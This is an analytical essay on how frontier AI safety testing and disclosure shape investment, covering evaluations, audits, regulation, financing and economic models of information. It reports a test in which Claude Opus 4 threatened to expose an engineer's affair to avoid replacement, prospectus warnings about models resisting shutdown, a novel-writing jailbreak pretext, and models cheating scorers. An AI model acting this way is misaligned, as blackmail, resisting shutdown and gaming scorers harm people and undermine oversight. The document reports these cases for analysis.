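# How safety evaluation and disclosure affect investment in frontier AI

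## Safety tests, disclosures and the money behind frontier AI

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models of the time, together with the companies that develop them, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Before these companies release a model, they and a few outside bodies run safety evaluations, which test whether it could cause serious harm. If the results are bad, the developer may fix the model, restrict it or hold it back. Investors also read the results, and developers need a great deal of their money to build the next model. If testing makes investors more confident, it may bring in funds that speed up the development whose dangers the testers want to contain. People who study AI policy disagree about whether this happens, and about whether the harm from faster development would outweigh the benefit of the tests.

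### What the tests examine

A capability evaluation measures what a model can do. Testers give the model tasks, such as repairing a program or breaking into a practice network, and record how many it completes. METR, a non-profit research group, publishes a well-known chart of models' time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. Developers and government bodies, such as the UK's AI Security Institute, both run capability evaluations.

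A model that can do something dangerous may never do it unasked, so testers also run behaviour evaluations, in which they stage situations to learn what a model tends to do. Anthropic described one such test in its May 2025 report on the model Claude Opus 4. The model worked as an assistant in an invented company and read e-mails implying that an engineer was about to replace it and was having an affair. It often threatened to reveal the affair. Anthropic still treats such behaviour as a business risk, and told investors in the papers for its October 2026 share offering that models could resist shutdown and resort to blackmail, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. Apollo Research, a British organisation, specialises in tests for deception.

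Safeguard evaluations test the protections around a model, such as classifiers, which are programs that screen requests and answers for signs of misuse. In CBS News' *With new Democratic Congress incoming, Illinois Gov. JB Pritzker calls for federal*, Scott Wisor of the Secure AI Project, a policy group, described a typical way around such protections, in which a user who wants to build a weapon claims to be writing a novel instead of asking directly. Testers try this disguise and many others, and count how often the model provides the answer. Developers have their own staff do this testing and also invite outsiders.

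In a third-party audit, an independent body examines the company as well as the model, using non-public information to check the developer's safety claims. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, suggest that this information could include the model's internals, records of how the company allocates computing power, and interviews with staff. They grade audits on four levels of assurance. At the lower levels, the auditor relies heavily on what the company provides, while at the highest, the auditor could rule out serious deception by the company. Current audits reach only the lowest level, and Brundage and colleagues consider the upper two not yet feasible. Scrutiny has recently begun to move closer with the use of embedded evaluators, who are outside testers working inside the company. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, understands that Anthropic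 will admit such evaluators even if its rivals do not.

### How the results get out

A safety test that nobody outside the company hears about can affect investors only through what the developer does as a result. The most familiar form of disclosure is the model report, or system card, which a developer publishes with a new model to describe its own tests. Outside evaluators also publish reports, but Brundage and colleagues note that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of assessments that draw on non-public information. An investor who reads a favourable outside report therefore has to consider whether other reports went unpublished.

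Incident reports cover what has already gone wrong. Anthropic, for example, disclosed that in September 2025 it had detected a Chinese state-sponsored group using its coding tool, Claude Code, to try to infiltrate roughly 30 targets. According to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*, the company included the episode in its share-offering papers a year later.

Those papers belong to the only disclosure channel meant for investors. A company that wants to sell shares to the American public must file a prospectus with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US market regulator, describing what could go wrong. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) is the first from a company that does little except build frontier models. According to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*, 93 of its 335 pages cover risk,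 compared with 38 of more than 250 for SpaceX, the rocket company that also develops the Grok models.

A long risk section is weak evidence that a company is being candid. Jay Ritter, who studies share offerings at the University of Florida, told CBS News that companies going public commonly include a sprawling list of risks. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic played the danger down. SEC staff can ask for a fuller discussion of risks when they review a draft (National Law Review, *Anthropic’s S-1*, 2026), but the SEC does not vouch for the accuracy of the final text.

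A prospectus also has a narrow purpose. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, objects that Anthropic wrote at such length about dangers to shareholders but said little about dangers to everyone else. Economists would call harm to people other than the company and its investors external harm. Shareholders have reason to care about it only to the extent that it leads to lawsuits, lost customers or new laws that affect the company.

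### What the law requires

Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) found in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* that the industry was opaque in key areas, and they argued for public transparency, third-party evaluation and a system for reporting harmful events. Legislators have since made parts of these proposals compulsory.

The European Union's AI Act has applied to general-purpose models since August 2025. Developers of the most powerful models must evaluate them, test them by attacking them as a hostile user would, and report serious incidents to the authorities. The Act does not require an outside auditor, and much of the paperwork goes to regulators rather than the public. In the United States, California's SB 53 requires certain frontier developers to adopt safety frameworks and report safety incidents. New York's RAISE Act requires large developers to publish safety protocols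 and report incidents within 72 hours. WXXI News reported in October 2026 that the New York law will take effect on 1 January 2027.

Illinois's SB 315 adds a yearly independent audit of frontier developers' safety practices, according to *Illinois’ Landmark AI Law Sets a New Standard for Oversight* (Edinger, 2026), which was published before the governor signed the bill. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027. Developers will have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if someone faces an imminent risk of death or serious injury, according to Fox 32 Chicago's *New Illinois laws in 2027*. Those reports go to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general, so investors may learn of an incident only if someone makes it public.

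Two California laws that Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2026 create a register of AI auditors and voluntary state credentials for them, but don't require developers to hire an auditor. One of the laws gives developers an incentive to do so, because an audit can help a company limit its legal liability for harm, as lawyers explain in Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* (2026).

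The United States has no comprehensive federal AI law. Six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, have signed a White House accord that calls for internal monitoring teams, external audits and a board committee to read the findings, but CBS News describes it as a nonbinding pledge. Outside Illinois, American developers therefore still decide whether to allow external audits.

### Who pays for frontier AI

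Training and running frontier models takes chips, data centres and electricity, together known in the industry as "compute". The largest source of money for compute is the big cloud companies' earnings from their other businesses. Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft expect capital expenditure of $720–740 billion in 2026, according to company guidance collected at the end of October in *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026). Only part of this spending serves frontier models, since the same data centres also run ordinary cloud computing and, at Meta, social networks.

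Until recently the four companies could comfortably fund their investments from their own cash. In the first nine months of 2025 they generated $144.3 billion more cash from operations than they invested, but in the same period of 2026 the surplus was only $1.3 billion, according to the Turkish article *Yapay zekâ için servet harcadılar! 9 ayda 497 milyar dolarlık yatırım* (2026). In the third quarter of 2026 only Microsoft had cash left after its investments, according to *Financial Times* figures cited in Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*.

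Borrowing makes up much of the difference. The same four companies and Oracle had sold more than $370 billion of bonds in 2026 by 4 November, roughly a fifth of all bonds sold by creditworthy American companies, according to The Standard's *Big Tech drives US corporate bond sales to annual record high*. Goldman Sachs analysts expect bonds to pay for 35% of the cloud companies' capital spending in 2027, about the same share as in 2026. Lenders also finance chips that a developer only rents. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books on what it costs to build* (2026) describes two such deals for Anthropic, worth $35 billion and $63 billion. In each, a company set up for the purpose borrows the money, buys the chips and leases them out, and the chipmaker Broadcom backs the debt.

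Private rounds, in which a company sells stakes to chosen investors, have mattered most to OpenAI. It announced a $122 billion round in March 2026, at a valuation of $852 billion. Interfax-Ukraine's *OpenAI провела інвестраунд на $15 млрд, отримавши оцінку в $1,25 трлн*, citing CNBC's unnamed sources, reports that it raised another $15 billion in November at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. The Rio Times' *OpenAI Reportedly Raises US$11 Billion* (2026) reports only $11 billion, as a first instalment, and its reporters found no written confirmation from the company. Companies began selling shares to the public on a comparable scale in the same year. SpaceX raised $75 billion in June, before an additional allotment, and Anthropic raised $81.3 billion in November, plus $26 billion from a private placement, according to The Tech Portal.

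These sums overlap, so adding them would count some dollars twice. For instance, Google has invested about $23 billion in Anthropic, and Anthropic has committed to spend at least $114.5 billion with Google through 2033.

How much safety tests can affect funding depends partly on whether the money needs an outsider's consent. Managers can put this year's earnings into data centres without convincing anyone new, but a company that issues bonds or shares has to find buyers for them. Because the cash margin is almost gone, further growth depends more on those buyers than it did in 2025. Safety information can therefore affect funding more than it used to, provided that investors pay attention to it.

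### What investors are unsure of

Investor uncertainty is the spread of an investor's estimates of a project's return. Two investors can expect the same average return but differ in how sure they are of it. Investors who face a wide spread often require a higher return before they invest, and that required return is the company's cost of capital.

Much of the doubt about frontier AI is commercial and concerns how capable the models will be and how much customers will pay for them. The Tech Portal reports that Anthropic has committed about $895 billion to purchases and leases, nearly all for compute. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said that the company could go bankrupt if it planned for tenfold annual growth and grew only fivefold. Capability evaluations are most directly relevant to this doubt, because a model that can finish longer tasks can do more paid work. Behaviour evaluations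 also matter, because customers will hesitate to hand their systems to a model that exceeds its instructions.

Investors also have to guess what a failure would cost. According to CBS News, Anthropic has warned them that people could sue it over harm caused by its models. Safeguard evaluations help investors judge this risk by showing how easily a criminal could misuse the product, and behaviour evaluations help by showing how likely the model is to do damage on its own. Investors can use an audit to check whether the company maintains the protections it advertises. In California, an audit may also reduce the company's liability.

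Any one company's tests are a weaker guide to what regulators will allow. Anthropic warned in its prospectus, quoted by Boston 25 News, that a serious incident involving any frontier model, including a rival's, could bring "sweeping regulatory responses". A spotless audit of Anthropic gives little protection against that. Tests of dangerous capabilities do provide some information about future rules, since the results give governments a reason to act. The same result can even reduce doubt about a model's commercial value while adding to doubt about regulation. If a model can break into well-defended networks, it is worth more to security firms, but a government is also more likely to restrict it.

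### From a test to external harm

The concern that testing speeds up AI rests on a causal chain with five links.

1. A test changes what investors believe. The result reaches them through one of the channels of disclosure and shifts either the return they expect or their uncertainty about it.
2. The belief changes funding. Investors offer more money or less, or ask for a different return. Bond buyers, for example, demanded 1.08 percentage points more from highly rated American technology companies than from the US government in autumn 2026, up from 0.76 at the end of 2025, according to newmoney's *Νέος πυρετός δανεισμού από τους τεχνολογικούς κολοσσούς για την AI* (2026). The article connects the rise with worry about the scale of spending on AI, and does not mention safety findings.
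3. Funding changes computing power, often after a delay. Anthropic had raised about $141 billion by late October 2026 and still held about $131 billion of it, by Mowshowitz's reckoning, and some of the chips it plans to pay for will not arrive until 2028 or later.
4. Computing power changes the pace of development, because researchers can train larger models and run more experiments.
5. A faster pace changes external harm. Developers and governments have less time to find and fix problems before the next model arrives. Anthropic itself told investors that AI could advance "beyond our ability to evaluate and safeguard new models".

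The whole effect is roughly the product of the strengths of its links, so one very weak link makes it small however strong the others are. The acceleration effect includes only the extra speed from investment that would not have happened without the test. If investors would have paid for the same data centres anyway, the test did not speed up development. The direct benefit of testing weighs against this effect. That benefit is the harm averted when a result leads a developer, a government or a user to act differently, and it does not depend on investors.

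Some people argue that safety testing feeds the AI race because impressive or reassuring results attract capital, and that the resulting speed does more damage than the tests prevent. Advocates of assurance also expect trustworthy checks to attract capital, but they welcome this because the money would favour developers who can show that their systems are safe. Others grant that testing may speed up development somewhat but argue that it prevents much more harm than the added speed causes. Still others doubt that safety results attract investment, and think such findings either frighten investors away or don't affect their decisions.

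## When information raises investment and when it lowers it

A safety test can raise investment in frontier AI only if investors would have held some money back without it. If they were going to invest anyway, a good result changes nothing, but a bad one may stop them. The effect therefore depends on how confident investors were beforehand, as well as on how strict the test is, who decides whether to publish the result, and what it costs to wait for it.

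### Why a test cannot raise confidence on average

Suppose an investor thinks a new model has a 50% chance of being safe enough to sell, and the developer is about to run a test that will settle the question. A pass will raise her estimate to 100% and a failure will lower it to 0%. Since she considers the two results equally likely, the average of her possible estimates after the test is still 50%.

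An investor should expect an honest test to leave her confidence unchanged on average, even if the test is inaccurate, provided that she knows how accurate it is. If she expected the result to make her more confident on average, she would already have a reason to be more confident. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) shows that this is the only limit on how a test can change a rational person's beliefs. A test may therefore make a small rise in her estimate likely and a large fall unlikely, or the reverse.

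An investor generally funds a project if her confidence in it is above a certain level and refuses if it is below. A test can therefore change average investment by moving her confidence across that threshold. If investment were strictly proportional to confidence, tests would not change average investment.

### A $10 billion project

Suppose a project to build a model costs $10 billion. It will return $16 billion if the model is safe enough to sell and $2 billion if it is not. If p is the chance that the model is safe enough, the investor expects a return of 16p + 2(1 − p) billion dollars. This exceeds the cost when p is greater than 8/14, or about 57%.

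Suppose an investor thinks a model has a 60% chance of passing a perfect test. She expects a return of $10.4 billion, so without the test she funds the $10 billion project. If the test comes first, she funds the project only if the model passes, so expected investment falls to $6 billion.

An investor who thinks a model has a 50% chance of being sound expects a return of only $9 billion, so she refuses to invest $10 billion. A perfect test will show that the model is sound half of the time, and she will then invest, so expected investment rises from zero to $5 billion.

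Now suppose the doubtful investor sees the result of a lenient test, which passes every sound model and three quarters of the unsound ones. Of 200 such models, all 100 sound ones pass, and so do 75 of the 100 unsound ones. A model that passes therefore has a 57% chance (100 in 175) of being sound, which is just enough for her to invest. Because 175 of the 200 models pass, expected investment is $8.75 billion, far more than with the perfect test.

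The table gives the averages for each case in billions of dollars.

| Chance that the model is sound | Test | Investment | Part spent on unsound models | Investor's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | None | 10 | 4 | 0.4 |
| 60% | Lenient | 9 | 3 | 1.2 |
| 60% | Perfect | 6 | 0 | 3.6 |
| 50% | None | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 50% | Lenient | 8.75 | 3.75 | 0 |
| 50% | Perfect | 5 | 0 | 3 |

Testing adds capital only in the 50% case, where the investor would otherwise have held back. At 60%, even the lenient test reduces investment, because an investor who was going to fund every model now turns away the few that fail. Anyone who argues that safety tests bring money into frontier AI therefore has to show that many investors would hold back without them.

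A lenient test can attract more investment than an accurate one, but the investor gains nothing from the leniency. At 50%, her average profit with the lenient test is zero, and $3.75 billion goes to models that nobody can safely sell. Given the choice, she would pick the perfect test in both cases. Her interest is still narrower than the public's, because a model can be safe enough to sell and still harm third parties.

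### Why leniency works on a rational investor

A sensible investor should not ignore a test just because it passes most bad models. Kamenica and Gentzkow show why with the example of a prosecutor and a judge. The judge thinks that 30% of defendants are guilty, and she convicts if the evidence makes guilt at least as likely as innocence. If the prosecutor's investigation always revealed the truth, she would convict 30% of defendants. The prosecutor does best with an investigation that incriminates every guilty defendant and three sevenths of the innocent ones. The judge then convicts 60% of defendants, although she knows that 70% are innocent and that the prosecutor designed the investigation to win convictions.

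The arithmetic is the same as for the $10 billion project. The highest possible chance of a favourable decision is the starting belief divided by the threshold, which is 30% divided by 50%, or 60%, for the judge and 50% divided by 57.1%, or 87.5%, for the doubtful investor. In both cases a bad result is conclusive, because no guilty defendant goes free and no sound model fails. A good result raises the belief only to the threshold, where Kamenica and Gentzkow assume that a person decides in the sender's favour. A real developer would probably need a slightly stricter test, to leave the investor some profit.

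They also assume that the sender cannot hide or distort the result, but AI developers can influence outside assessments, as Brundage and colleagues noted. A developer who pays for a test may also be able to choose a lenient tester. *Quality Disclosure and Certification* (Dranove and Jin, 2010) lists the accuracy of certifiers among the three main theoretical questions about quality disclosure.

Another assumption is that the sender and the receiver start from the same belief. *Bayesian persuasion with heterogeneous priors*, by Alonso and Câmara, studies the case where their beliefs differ. Suppose the developer is 90% sure that its model is sound, while the investor is only 50% sure. The investor expects a perfect test to leave her confidence at 50% on average, but the developer expects it to raise her confidence to 90% on average. A developer that trusts its own model may therefore pay for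 a strict test to raise money.

A large company also has many investors, who need different levels of confidence before they invest. Its total funding therefore rises gradually with confidence, and fastest around the levels that many investors require. While most investors are still sceptical, a gain in confidence brings in more money than an equal loss would drive away, so testing raises average funding. Once most have invested, a further gain adds little and a loss could drive away a lot of money, so testing lowers average funding.

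### The option to wait

In the $10 billion example the investor has to decide at once, but a real investor can often wait. Bernanke (1980), in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment*, worked out when she should, assuming that investors cannot recover money they have spent and that they learn more about the returns over time. The freedom to postpone a project then has a value of its own, like an option to buy a share later at a price agreed now. An investor who commits gives up that option, so she may be right to turn down a project today even though she expects it to make a profit.

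Bernanke's rule is to invest only if delay would cost more than the chance of a mistake multiplied by the loss it would cause. The investor who puts the chance of a sound model at 60% sees a 40% chance of losing $8 billion, which is an expected loss of $3.2 billion. If a perfectly accurate test result is due next year, she should wait for it unless she expects the delay to cost more than that.

An investor has reason to wait for information only if it might be bad news, because she will benefit from good news even if she has already committed. Safety tests are meant mainly to uncover bad news, so investors have reason to wait for the results. Bernanke shows that this argument applies even to investors who like risk.

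He also points out that uncertainty doesn't affect the decision if nobody expects to resolve it soon. A developer that announces a test may therefore slow its own funding for a while, because an investor at 60% who would otherwise have invested immediately now has a reason to wait. If investors are already waiting, an early result can lead them to invest sooner. The effect of testing on the pace of development thus depends on when the results arrive as well as what they are.

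In another of Bernanke's examples, oil exporters form a cartel and nobody knows how long it will last. Investors in the importing country can buy machines that use a lot of energy, which would be a mistake if the cartel lasts, or machines that save energy, which would be a mistake if it collapses. They may buy neither until the cartel's future is clearer, and then buy many at once. A serious AI incident could stop funding in the same way if investors did not know how governments would respond, and a credible investigation could restart it.

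How strongly this applies to AI depends on how much money investors could recover if a project failed. Pindyck argues in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment* that most investment is largely irreversible and that firms can usually delay it. A developer cannot recover the cost of training a model that proves unusable. The owner of a data centre can rent it to other customers, and so loses less from a bad result for one model. That protection is weaker against bad news about AI in general, because other customers would then want less computing power too.

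### Disclosure and the cost of capital

So far the investor has cared only about her average profit. Most investors also want compensation for risk, which raises the company's cost of capital. If she requires a 10% return, the $10 billion project has to bring in $11 billion on average, and the chance of success she needs rises from 57% to 64%. Information that lowers the cost of capital can therefore increase investment even if it doesn't change her estimate of the chance of success.

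Disclosure might raise investment by making shares easier to sell. Buyers worry that the seller knows something they don't, and large investors worry most because they may later have to sell a large holding to equally suspicious buyers. Diamond and Verrecchia (1991), in *Disclosure, Liquidity, and the Cost of Capital*, show that a company can reduce this problem by publishing information. Large investors then demand more of its shares, which lowers its cost of capital, and large companies gain most.

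Diamond and Verrecchia find that the benefit of disclosure has a limit, because disclosure also reduces the amount of risk that market makers, the dealers who stand ready to buy and sell shares, can take on. The share price is therefore highest when some investors still know more than others. The argument concerns traded securities, so it is more relevant to a company listed on a stock exchange than to a private funding round whose investors expect to hold their stakes for years.

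A different argument starts from the fact that investors can spread their money over many companies. If one company's model fails a test and another's passes, an investor who owns shares in both has little reason to demand extra return for the uncertainty about either. She cannot avoid the risks that hit all her companies together. Lambert, Leuz and Verrecchia (2007), in *Accounting Information, Disclosure, and the Cost of Capital*, put this into a formula for a company's price:

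price = (expected cash flow − discount for shared risk) ÷ (1 + risk-free interest rate)

The discount is larger when the company's cash flow moves more closely with the combined cash flow of all companies, as measured by covariance. It is smaller when investors as a group tolerate more risk.

Lambert and colleagues show that better information about a company's future cash flow reduces this covariance as investors estimate it. If investors knew exactly what the company would earn, the covariance would be zero, because no uncertainty would remain to move with the market. In the simplest version of the theory, a report that halved the variance in their forecast would also halve the covariance. Investors cannot get the same benefit by diversifying, because the report reduces the company's covariance with every other company at once. This also reduces the other companies' shared risk, so one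 company's disclosure can slightly lower the cost of capital for the rest.

The effect of AI safety tests on investment depends largely on what kind of uncertainty they remove. A flaw in one model that is unrelated to how other companies perform adds nothing to the risk that companies share, so learning about it should not change the return a diversified investor requires. Information about how governments would respond to a disaster concerns all AI companies and could have a larger effect. An investor with most of her wealth in one developer has reason to care about both kinds of information, because she cannot diversify.

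Disclosure also affects what companies do. If disclosure makes it harder for managers to take company money for themselves, the share price rises and the cost of capital generally falls. But better information may also lead a company to choose different investments, and Lambert and colleagues find that this can raise or lower its cost of capital. For example, a developer that learns its safeguards work might start a riskier project.

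The theory gives some support to the idea that disclosure makes capital cheaper, but it doesn't establish a general law. Verrecchia (2001), in *Essays on Disclosure*, found no comprehensive theory of disclosure in the literature he surveyed, only many specialised analyses. He warned that results for a market with one risky asset often reverse when investors can choose among several. Whether unequal knowledge among investors matters also depends on the market. In *Information Asymmetry, Information Precision, and the Cost of Capital*, Lambert, Leuz and Verrecchia show that, under perfect competition, the cost of capital depends on the average precision of investors' information, not on how unequally that information is distributed.

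### When silence is bad news

Developers usually know their test results before investors do and can often choose whether to publish them. *What the Seller Won't Tell You* (Milgrom, 2008) gives the example of a share offering in which the company's officers present audited accounts, an earnings forecast and an impressive demonstration of their technology, and the investor has to consider what they may have left out.

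Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each argued in 1981 that, under simple conditions, a seller cannot hide anything by staying silent. For example, four developers might be worth $4, $8, $12 and $16 billion, depending on how safe their models have proved. If all of them stay silent, investors can only value each at the average, $10 billion. The two worth more than that gain by publishing their results. Investors then know that a silent developer is worth either $4 billion or $8 billion, so they value each at $6 billion, and the developer worth $8 billion publishes too. Only the developer worth $4 billion stays silent, and investors can infer its value.

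Economists call this process unravelling. It works only if publishing costs nothing, investors can verify what they read, and they know that every developer has a result to publish.

*Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (Dye, 1985) explains why companies can withhold bad news when investors are unsure whether they have any information to give. Suppose that only half of the developers at each value have tested their models. A silent developer may then be hiding a bad result or may have no result at all. Tested developers worth $12 or $16 billion still publish, while tested developers worth $4 or $8 billion stay silent, as the untested ones do. Investors value a silent developer at about $8.7 billion, which is more than twice what the $4 billion developers are worth.

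This kind of silence can also reduce investment. Suppose 100 developers each want $10 billion for the project described earlier, and 60 of them have sound models. Without tests, investors fund all 100. Now suppose half of the developers with sound models and half of those without run a perfect test. The 30 that pass publish their results. The 20 that fail keep quiet, and so do the 50 that never ran the test. Of these 70 silent developers, only 30 have sound models, or 43%, which is below the 57% that investors need. Investors therefore fund only the 30 that published. If the other 50 developers also test their models, funding recovers to 60 projects. Testing by some developers can therefore reduce funding for others and pressure them to test too.

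Developers may also have good reasons for silence. A detailed report on a model's hacking ability could help rivals, and a report on its safeguards could help criminals get around them. Dye excludes such cases by considering only information whose release would not affect a company's future earnings. In these cases, investors cannot easily tell whether a silent developer is being cautious or hiding bad results.

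When a law requires developers to run a test, investors know that a result exists, so they can infer more from a developer's decision not to publish it. This is true even if the results go only to a regulator. The European Union's AI Act may have this effect for the evaluations it requires. It has less of this effect for optional tests, because an outsider cannot know which of them a developer has run.

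### Why uncertainty can attract investors

Uncertainty can encourage investment in the shares of a fast-growing company, even though the option to wait and the cost of capital both suggest that it deters investment. Pastor and Veronesi (2004), in *Was There a Nasdaq Bubble in the Late 1990s?*, explain why with a standard formula in which a share's price equals its next dividend divided by the difference between the investor's discount rate and the dividend's growth rate. The price rises faster and faster as growth approaches the discount rate, so an increase in growth adds more to the price than an equal decrease takes away.

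Advisor Perspectives' *This is How the AI Stock Boom Plays Out* (2025) applies the idea to AI shares, using a dividend of $1 and a discount rate of 10%. If investors are certain that the dividend will grow by 5% a year, the share is worth $20. If they think growth is equally likely to be 1% or 9%, which still averages 5%, the share is worth $55.56, the average of about $11 at 1% growth and $100 at 9%. At the higher price, the company can raise a given sum by selling a smaller stake, so uncertainty about its growth makes capital cheaper.

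Pastor and Veronesi used a more elaborate version to examine technology share prices in March 2000, when the Nasdaq index reached 5,048.62. The index was at 1,114 in August 1996 and fell back to that level in October 2002. They calculated how much uncertainty about future growth would justify the peak, and found that amount high but plausible. They do not claim that investors were fully rational. The large numbers also depend on the assumption that a company can keep growing at nearly the discount rate for a very long time.

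Investors have no reason to expect, before the result arrives, that a safety test will lower the share price, even though it may reduce uncertainty. A result that ruled out both very high and very low growth would lower the price, because losing the best case would reduce it more than losing the worst case would raise it. But a test could also show that one of the extremes is true. In the example, news that settled the growth rate would send the price to $100 or to about $11, and the average would still be $55.56. The argument does undermine the assumption that a company with uncertain growth must be short of money until a test reassures its investors.

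Limited liability makes uncertainty more attractive to shareholders. They can lose what they paid for their shares, but they do not normally have to pay the company's debts or the damages it owes. Suppose one plan is certain to leave a company with $12 billion, while another is equally likely to leave it with $30 billion or with damages that exceed its assets by $6 billion. Both plans average $12 billion. Under the risky plan, shareholders receive either $30 billion or nothing, an average of $15 billion, and if the plan fails, the company's victims or creditors bear the unpaid $6 billion.

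The same cap makes shareholders less interested in safety than the public is. If shareholders have $10 billion in a company whose model could cause $50 billion of damage, a safety measure that cuts the risk from 2% to 1% prevents $500 million of damage on average but saves shareholders only $100 million. Investors may therefore give a safety result, good or bad, much less attention than its public importance would justify.

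The cap matters more for a young company with few assets than for a company like Google, which could pay large damages out of its other business. It also applies differently to lenders. A bondholder can lose the whole loan but earns at most the agreed interest, so she gains nothing from a small chance of enormous success. Bonds now pay for a large part of AI data centres, so some of the industry's money comes from lenders, who have more reason than shareholders to worry about disasters.

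Fear of losing a race can also remove much of the reason to wait, because it raises the cost of delay in Bernanke's rule. The investor who puts the chance of a sound model at 60% would normally wait a year for a perfect test. But if waiting would give a rival a head start that cut her return on a sound model from $16 billion to less than about $10.7 billion, she does better to invest at once.

A race can also lower the funding threshold. Suppose a company will lose $2 billion of its existing business to a rival if it does not build the new model. Building then only has to be better than losing $2 billion, so the chance of success it needs falls from 57% to 43%. An investor who puts the chance at 50% will fund the project without a test, and a perfect test would cut expected investment from $10 billion to $5 billion. Without the race, the same test would raise expected investment from nothing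 to $5 billion.

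## The view that testing feeds the race for capital

Investors who fear falling behind are less willing to wait, and public test results can increase that fear by showing which companies are ahead and how fast they are all improving. Critics who make this point about safety testing are usually thinking of METR's time-horizon chart. METR publishes the chart so that policymakers and the public can follow the pace of AI, but investors use it too. In January 2026, two partners at Sequoia Capital, a leading venture capital firm, used it to tell founders which trend to bet on.

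### How METR builds the chart

METR first hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, and times them on tasks such as debugging a program or training a small model. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the length of a task is usually the geometric mean of the successful participants' times, though METR uses estimates for some tasks. METR then gives a model each task six times and has a program score the results. Reviewers look for runs in which the model cheated the scorer.

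A model fails more often as tasks get longer, so METR fits a logistic curve to its results. If t is the time a task takes a skilled human, the curve has the form

chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)^b)

where h is the model's time horizon and b sets how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. For a task as long as the horizon, t ÷ h is 1 and the chance is 50%. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 has a horizon of about 4.9 hours, and its b works out at about 0.77. The curve therefore gives it an 80% chance at a 49-minute task and a 23% chance at a 24-hour one. These times describe how hard the tasks are. When a model succeeds, it usually finishes several times faster than a person would.

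The first version of the chart, in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), showed that the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and perhaps faster since 2024. After a revision with more tasks, METR (2026) put the doubling time since 2023 at 131 days, or a little over four months. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) lists some of the horizons: 4 minutes for GPT-4 in March 2023, 40 minutes for o1 in December 2024, 3 hours for GPT-5 in August 2025 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026.

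The latest of these figures are very imprecise. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* gives the following values from METR's data file as of October 2026, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

| Model | Release | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 4.9 hours (2.7–10.4) | 49 minutes (21–105) |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 5.9 hours (3.3–13.6) | 66 minutes (32–132) |
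| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12.0 hours (5.3–60.6) | 70 minutes (27–170) |

The 80% horizon matters more to a customer who wants to hand over work without checking it, but it has grown more slowly. Between the two Claude models, the 50% horizon more than doubled, while the 80% horizon rose by less than half.

The intervals widened because the best models had begun to solve even METR's hardest tasks. In May 2026, when METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, it warned that it could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented METR's next round of tests in November. METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises reporting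 by *MIT Technology Review*. The exponential trend continues on tasks where a computer can check the answer, but models do worse on work that needs judgement. For example, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff did not consider any of the designs useful.

### The case against measuring

*Measuring Is Not Enough Anymore* (2026) is an essay by someone who built one of METR's tasks and is now less proud of having done so. It argues that if AI automates a great deal of work, developers, investors and suppliers will collect the gains, while everyone else bears the danger and loses jobs. It also argues that investors can use the chart to forecast what AI will be able to do in a few years, but that the public gets less from it, because people who use AI every day already have a fair idea of what it can do, even if that idea is six months out of date.

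According to the essay, the chart's most widely read users include a venture capital firm and journalists writing about the boom, and they emphasise safety no more than other writers on frontier AI. Investors therefore encounter METR's warning about the speed of AI as a growth forecast.

The next premise, based on a comparison with Moore's law, is that an industry's belief in such a forecast can help make it come true. Gordon Moore, a co-founder of the chipmaker Intel, predicted that the number of components on a chip would keep doubling at a regular interval. It did so for decades, partly because chipmakers treated the prediction as a schedule. Moore said in 2000 that it had become a self-fulfilling prophecy, since companies that moved more slowly fell behind, so "everybody invests to move at least as fast as that curve suggests". Carver Mead, who gave the law its name, had said in 1992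 that it was really about human activity and "what you're allowed to believe".

METR's chart could work the same way. A developer that expects its rivals' horizons to double every four months will try to buy enough computing power to keep up. Its backers will pay because they expect the same thing, and if every developer does this, the forecast comes true. This can happen even if nobody trains a model on METR's tasks or aims for a high score, although the essay's author suspects that companies do aim for one. The chart would then speed up the progress it measures, and the author tentatively concludes that it makes a catastrophe more likely.

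Some people who worry about AI risk think measurement also speeds up development directly. A good benchmark shows engineers which changes to a model work, so it would help a developer even if no investor read it. The usual defence is that benchmarks improve forecasts, show which protections society needs to build, could help governments verify a future treaty, and may help people decide when to raise the alarm. Sceptics reply that developers have already reported alarming results and then released their models anyway. They argue that if the warnings change nothing, even a small speed-up makes the tests harmful on balance.

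*Measuring Is Not Enough Anymore* concedes that governments also learn from the chart and probably serve their citizens better than private companies do. Paul Christiano, whose research centre gave rise to METR, has defended sharing capability information more broadly.

### How the chart reached investors

The clearest documented case of an investor using METR's results is Sequoia Capital's *2026*, an essay by the partners Pat Grady and Sonya Huang. They write that if there is one exponential curve to bet on, it is the performance of agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks by themselves. They cite METR's finding of a seven-month doubling time and extend it to predict that agents will reliably complete a full day of expert work by 2028, a year of it by 2034 and a century of it by 2037.

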